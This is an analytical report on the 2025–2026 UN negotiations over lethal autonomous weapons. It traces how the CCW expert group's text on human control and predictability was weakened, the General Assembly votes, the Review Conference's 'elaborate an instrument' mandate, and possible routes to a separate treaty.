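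In den Bosch also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the attack's planners have chosen, such as a particular formation. A drone that chooses its own victims within a category such as "people with rifles" meets the definition, but one that a commander sends after a particular platoon apparently may not. That could be a serious gap, because the drone might still decide which soldiers to hit and when, and one of them might have surrendered since the commander last looked.

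### Human judgement and control

The campaign's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", appears in neither version. Human Rights Watch said that the substance mattered more than the term, but by September it wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Bonnie Docherty asked states for this change in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), delivered on the second day of the final session.

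They seem not to have done so. When delegates discussed the adopted report the following week, the chair, Brazil and the United States all spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise them "directly or indirectly". A government might therefore argue that limits built into the software count as control. Human Rights Watch reads the report more generously, as affirming that the law requires both human control and human judgment.

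The larger problem for the campaign is that both texts treat human control as a means of complying with the law. A state that believes its weapon complies could conclude that it already has enough control. The campaign wants people to control the use of force even when a machine could follow the rules without them.

### What the negotiators cut

The chair made one of the largest cuts two days before the adoption. Under the December text, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.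 He therefore removed the paragraph and left the issue to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

More cuts followed on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after the UN switched off its cameras and campaigners had to leave the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

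According to Human Rights Watch, the main losses from the draft are its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final report also covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered international law in general.

Dropping design and development matters because much of a weapon's behaviour is fixed before a commander receives it. If its designers trained it on poor data, limiting the area and time in which it operates may reduce the damage but won't correct the fault. The narrower legal scope weakens the link to human rights law, which the campaign would need for rules on policing. The chair and Brazil described the new wording as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which differs slightly from Human Rights Watch's description. Their version might leave room for the human rights rules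 that still apply during a war, but not for ordinary policing.

Predictability and reliability help users judge beforehand what a weapon will do, while traceability and explainability help investigators find out afterwards what it did and why. Russia strongly opposed a paragraph on all four terms in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will. The terms were missing from the December 2025 text, returned in the 2026 drafts and disappeared again on the last day. Brazil complained afterwards that predictability, reliability and traceability had been in "all the previous versions", but the December text had omitted them.

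According to the chair, the adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That helps people control a weapon before an attack, but is much less help in investigating the attack afterwards. Brazil also said the report failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The December text had included that ban, which was the closest governments had come to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

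France named further gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Docherty had asked states to keep a rule that only a human could change those parameters. Without such a rule, a commander who set a narrow target description could not be sure the weapon would stay within it.

One reported cut is harder to interpret. IANS says that the two delegations removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. If the requirement covered every target, few of the weapons would still have been autonomous. The December text was looser. It required people to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they related to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The Post may have been describing a later version of that clause.

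### Who weakened the text, and why

Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had both proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Austria later said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

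There is less evidence about their allies. Le Poidevin reports that India and Turkey, like the United States, preferred something closer to guidelines, and that the United States had formally asked at least six countries for support on the draft. That shows a common position, but not who asked for which deletion.

The American delegation gave a legal reason for its changes. On 3 September it said that its remaining concern was "really a technical exercise" to ensure that the text stated existing law accurately and made clear which parts were not law. It pointed out that the states in the room belonged to different treaties. This is a fair concern about a document that mixes old obligations with new recommendations. It could explain why the lawyers wanted to rewrite a sentence that presented predictability as a legal requirement, but not why they could not keep predictability as a recommendation.

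After the adoption, the United States said the group had simply needed more time on some issues, such as when to review modified weapons. Russia had asked on 3 September for "fine-tuning" to give the text its final balance. It later said its opposition to new restrictions had not changed. Neither government answered the Post's questions about the deletions.

In den Bosch, the chair, defended the compromise, and with it his own three years of work. He told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the agreed elements were a "monumental result" and the report "an important milestone", while acknowledging that every delegation had made difficult concessions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the consensus "an important step in the regulation" of these weapons. In den Bosch had a good argument, since states that disagree about whether a treaty is necessary had accepted a common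 description of the weapons and some role for human judgment.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the report was "significantly watered down" but still a "sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". Four days before the adoption, it had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, saying that anything less would undo their progress. The change is understandable, because rejecting the weaker report would have left campaigners without an agreed text, and negotiators can restore what the experts removed. In CCW negotiations, however, the United States and Russia could use the consensus rule to keep the same words out again.

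## The campaign at the United Nations, 2025 to November 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the campaign tried to use its large majorities in the General Assembly to press the CCW, where any party can block a decision. It wanted the Review Conference of November 2026 to order negotiations on a binding treaty. Nearly 100 states supported this goal in Geneva but did not achieve it.

### The votes in New York

Van Rooijen gave her speech at the Assembly's consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). States that had never joined the CCW could take part. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, also gave a briefing. In the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he read out his group's mandate and called it "a carefully crafted formula".

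The campaign wanted more meetings of this kind but did not get them. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted a resolution that only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Austria and 30 co-sponsors had put forward the text, which also asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign found it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish for treaty talks. The sponsors had evidently decided to support the expert group rather than compete with it.

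On 29 October 2026 the committee used firmer wording than a year earlier, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The committee cast 161 votes in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. These figures exclude the full Assembly's votes, which usually follow in December. Support barely changed over the two years, but in 2026 states were voting for a stronger demand.

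Five states voted against in 2025, and eight abstained. In 2026, the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

The United States explained its position in a working paper six days after the 2026 vote. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the paper in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and can apply it without waiting for ratification. Like Russia, it sees no need for new legal limits. Neither country objects to talking about the weapons, which helps explain why both vote against the resolutions but stay in the CCW's discussions.

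### How many states want a treaty?

The resolution that 163 states supported in October 2026 referred to "an instrument", which could also mean voluntary guidelines, so a yes vote was not a vote for a treaty. In its August 2026 briefing for diplomats, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. At least 33 of the states that voted yes in October were therefore not on the campaign's list. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, but according to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that all four resisted binding rules at the Review Conference.

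The 130 states must include some outside the CCW, since the convention has only 128 parties and several of them oppose a treaty. States that are not parties can vote in New York but cannot take part in the CCW's decisions.

A smaller group of states has said it is ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states said so in a joint statement. By August 2026 the campaign put the number at over 70, of which 66 were CCW parties. This is a better measure of commitment than general support for a treaty, because these states have accepted a particular starting point. But they did so before the cuts of September 2026, so a government could now say that it had endorsed a different text.

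Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign published a further count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three quarters of the membership. The Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces gives a similar figure of nearly 100 countries in favour of negotiating a binding ban. But only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline that the campaign wanted.

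Polls also show wide public support. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which wants binding rules. In the survey, 94% of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. That is easy to agree to, and the result is little indication of whether people would accept a treaty that Russia had not joined.

### The rival mandates

In its August briefing, the campaign asked for a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument within one year. It argued that a decade of discussion had produced enough common ground, and that states could settle the rest by negotiating.

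Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed much the same in October. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Van Rooijen told Løvold that "we urgently need this kind of political will" and that "nothing less than a time-bound negotiation mandate on a legally binding instrument" would do (*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

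On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, offered a slower version with a draft protocol in 2028. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven states** | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
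| **Schialer (Peru)** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
| **Adopted mandate** | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Some European governments took a middle position. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The conference could fall back on these proposals when talks on a protocol stalled.

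Before the conference, the campaign had said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or one with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

### Five days in Geneva

On the conference's first morning, Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Politico reported that Russia also kept observers out, including the European Union. Delegates got around Russia's veto on the discussion by holding it informally, but they still needed Russia's consent for any decision.

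They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual business of a Review Conference.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the closed meetings. Løvold favours a treaty, and he bases his account of Russia's motives on talk in the corridors, but he reports the successive drafts almost hour by hour.

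Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key parts of that proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon the screen showed the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

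The majority then gave up the framework protocol for a plain protocol, then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". That no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

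Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia's refusal was the last obstacle, but Swissinfo also names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate, and the American proposal was further from a treaty than anything the majority put on the screen. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

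A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, so without a deal the CCW might have had no group working on autonomous weapons. Some campaigners would have preferred that, because it would have given governments a clear reason to start again outside the CCW.

### "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

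According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the UN's final document, the expert group will draw up an instrument under the adopted text "without prejudging its nature", in the words of the old mandate. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

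The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress when the CCW's parties meet on 10–12 November, and the group's report is due at their 2028 meeting. The UN estimates that ten days of meetings will cost $348,700.

The new mandate is some progress. The previous one was only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The group will now write the instrument itself, in two years rather than three. The conference endorsed the September elements as the basis for it.

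The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The more serious omission is what kind of document the CCW group is supposed to write. A delegation that expects voluntary guidelines may accept wording that it would fight in a treaty, then refuse in 2028 to make that wording binding.

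The consensus rule also works against the United States, because treaty supporters can block a recommendation that the instrument be voluntary. But if the group fails, existing law stays in place, which favors the states that oppose new law.

### Van Rooijen's response, and others

Van Rooijen said that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle". She said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Her organisation called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator.

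The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but it saw the number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. Before the conference, it had asked for binding rules within a year, a request the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo supported.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement".

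The Swiss can fairly point out that all 128 parties, including Russia and the United States, have now agreed to draft something, but the mandate specifies no legal outcome, and the campaign had said in advance that states should reject such a text. Van Rooijen's reaction was about the consequences of delay. She has yet to resolve the harder question of whether the campaign should put its limited staff and money into two more years of CCW meetings or into getting negotiations started elsewhere.

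### Two ways round a veto

The campaign had prepared for failure. In its August briefing, it told diplomats that the route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and that willing states should go ahead if others refused.

One route is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state or group of states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views and must call a negotiating conference if a majority, currently 65, agree. Every state may attend, including those outside the CCW.

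The campaign had counted 66 parties as ready to negotiate on the rolling text, one more than needed for a majority. But parties ready to negotiate in an ordinary CCW meeting might not be willing to defy Russia and the United States, and several of the strongest supporters gave way in November. A party that did not reply to the Secretary-General would also not count towards the majority.

Article 8 removes the veto over starting negotiations, but a determined opponent might still claim one over the result. The article provides for states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could insist on that precedent at the conference, and supporters could reply that a conference sets its own rules of procedure.

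The other route is a separate treaty. In 1996, after CCW talks had produced only partial limits on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and they finished in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007, and states adopted that treaty the next year. In both cases the final conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The General Assembly could also start such talks by majority vote.

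A separate treaty needs governments willing to pay for it, host the talks and put up with pressure from allies. The new CCW mandate may make such governments harder to find before 2028, because any government that would rather not choose can say that the expert group should finish first. Løvold concludes the opposite, that states serious about protecting people must now pursue legal limits on the weapons "elsewhere".

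### Would it matter without the military powers?

日本時事新聞 argues against going ahead alone from Japan's point of view. North Korea, Russia and Japan's ally, the United States, voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If all four stayed out of a treaty that Japan joined, Japan would have obligations while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and that states with advanced technology had to take part.

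The landmine and cluster munition treaties faced the same objection. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Even so, the landmine treaty's roughly 160 member states have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The cluster munition treaty has about 110 members, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons.

Once a major war began, the landmine and cluster munition treaties did much less to restrain states that had not joined them. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The United States had cut back on both, but it began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved the transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania, one of the five states that left the landmine treaty, also left the cluster munition treaty in 2025.

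Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines in at least one respect. Many generals thought they could manage without landmines, whereas armies are spending heavily on autonomy because they expect it to win battles. Most of the states that want a treaty probably have few autonomous weapons, so it would first affect what they buy and build later. That effect could still be considerable, since it would shrink the market for the weapons and keep them out of many smaller wars and police forces. The treaty would do least in a war like the one in Ukraine, where the fighting is driving the development of these weapons.

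The landmine ban is easy to understand and leaves little room for excuses, and the campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people could work similarly. It would be much harder to shame anyone with a rule requiring "context-appropriate" human judgment. Governments negotiating outside the CCW could adopt the campaign's ban without American or Russian consent, but they would have a better chance of keeping those two countries in the negotiations if they worked inside it.
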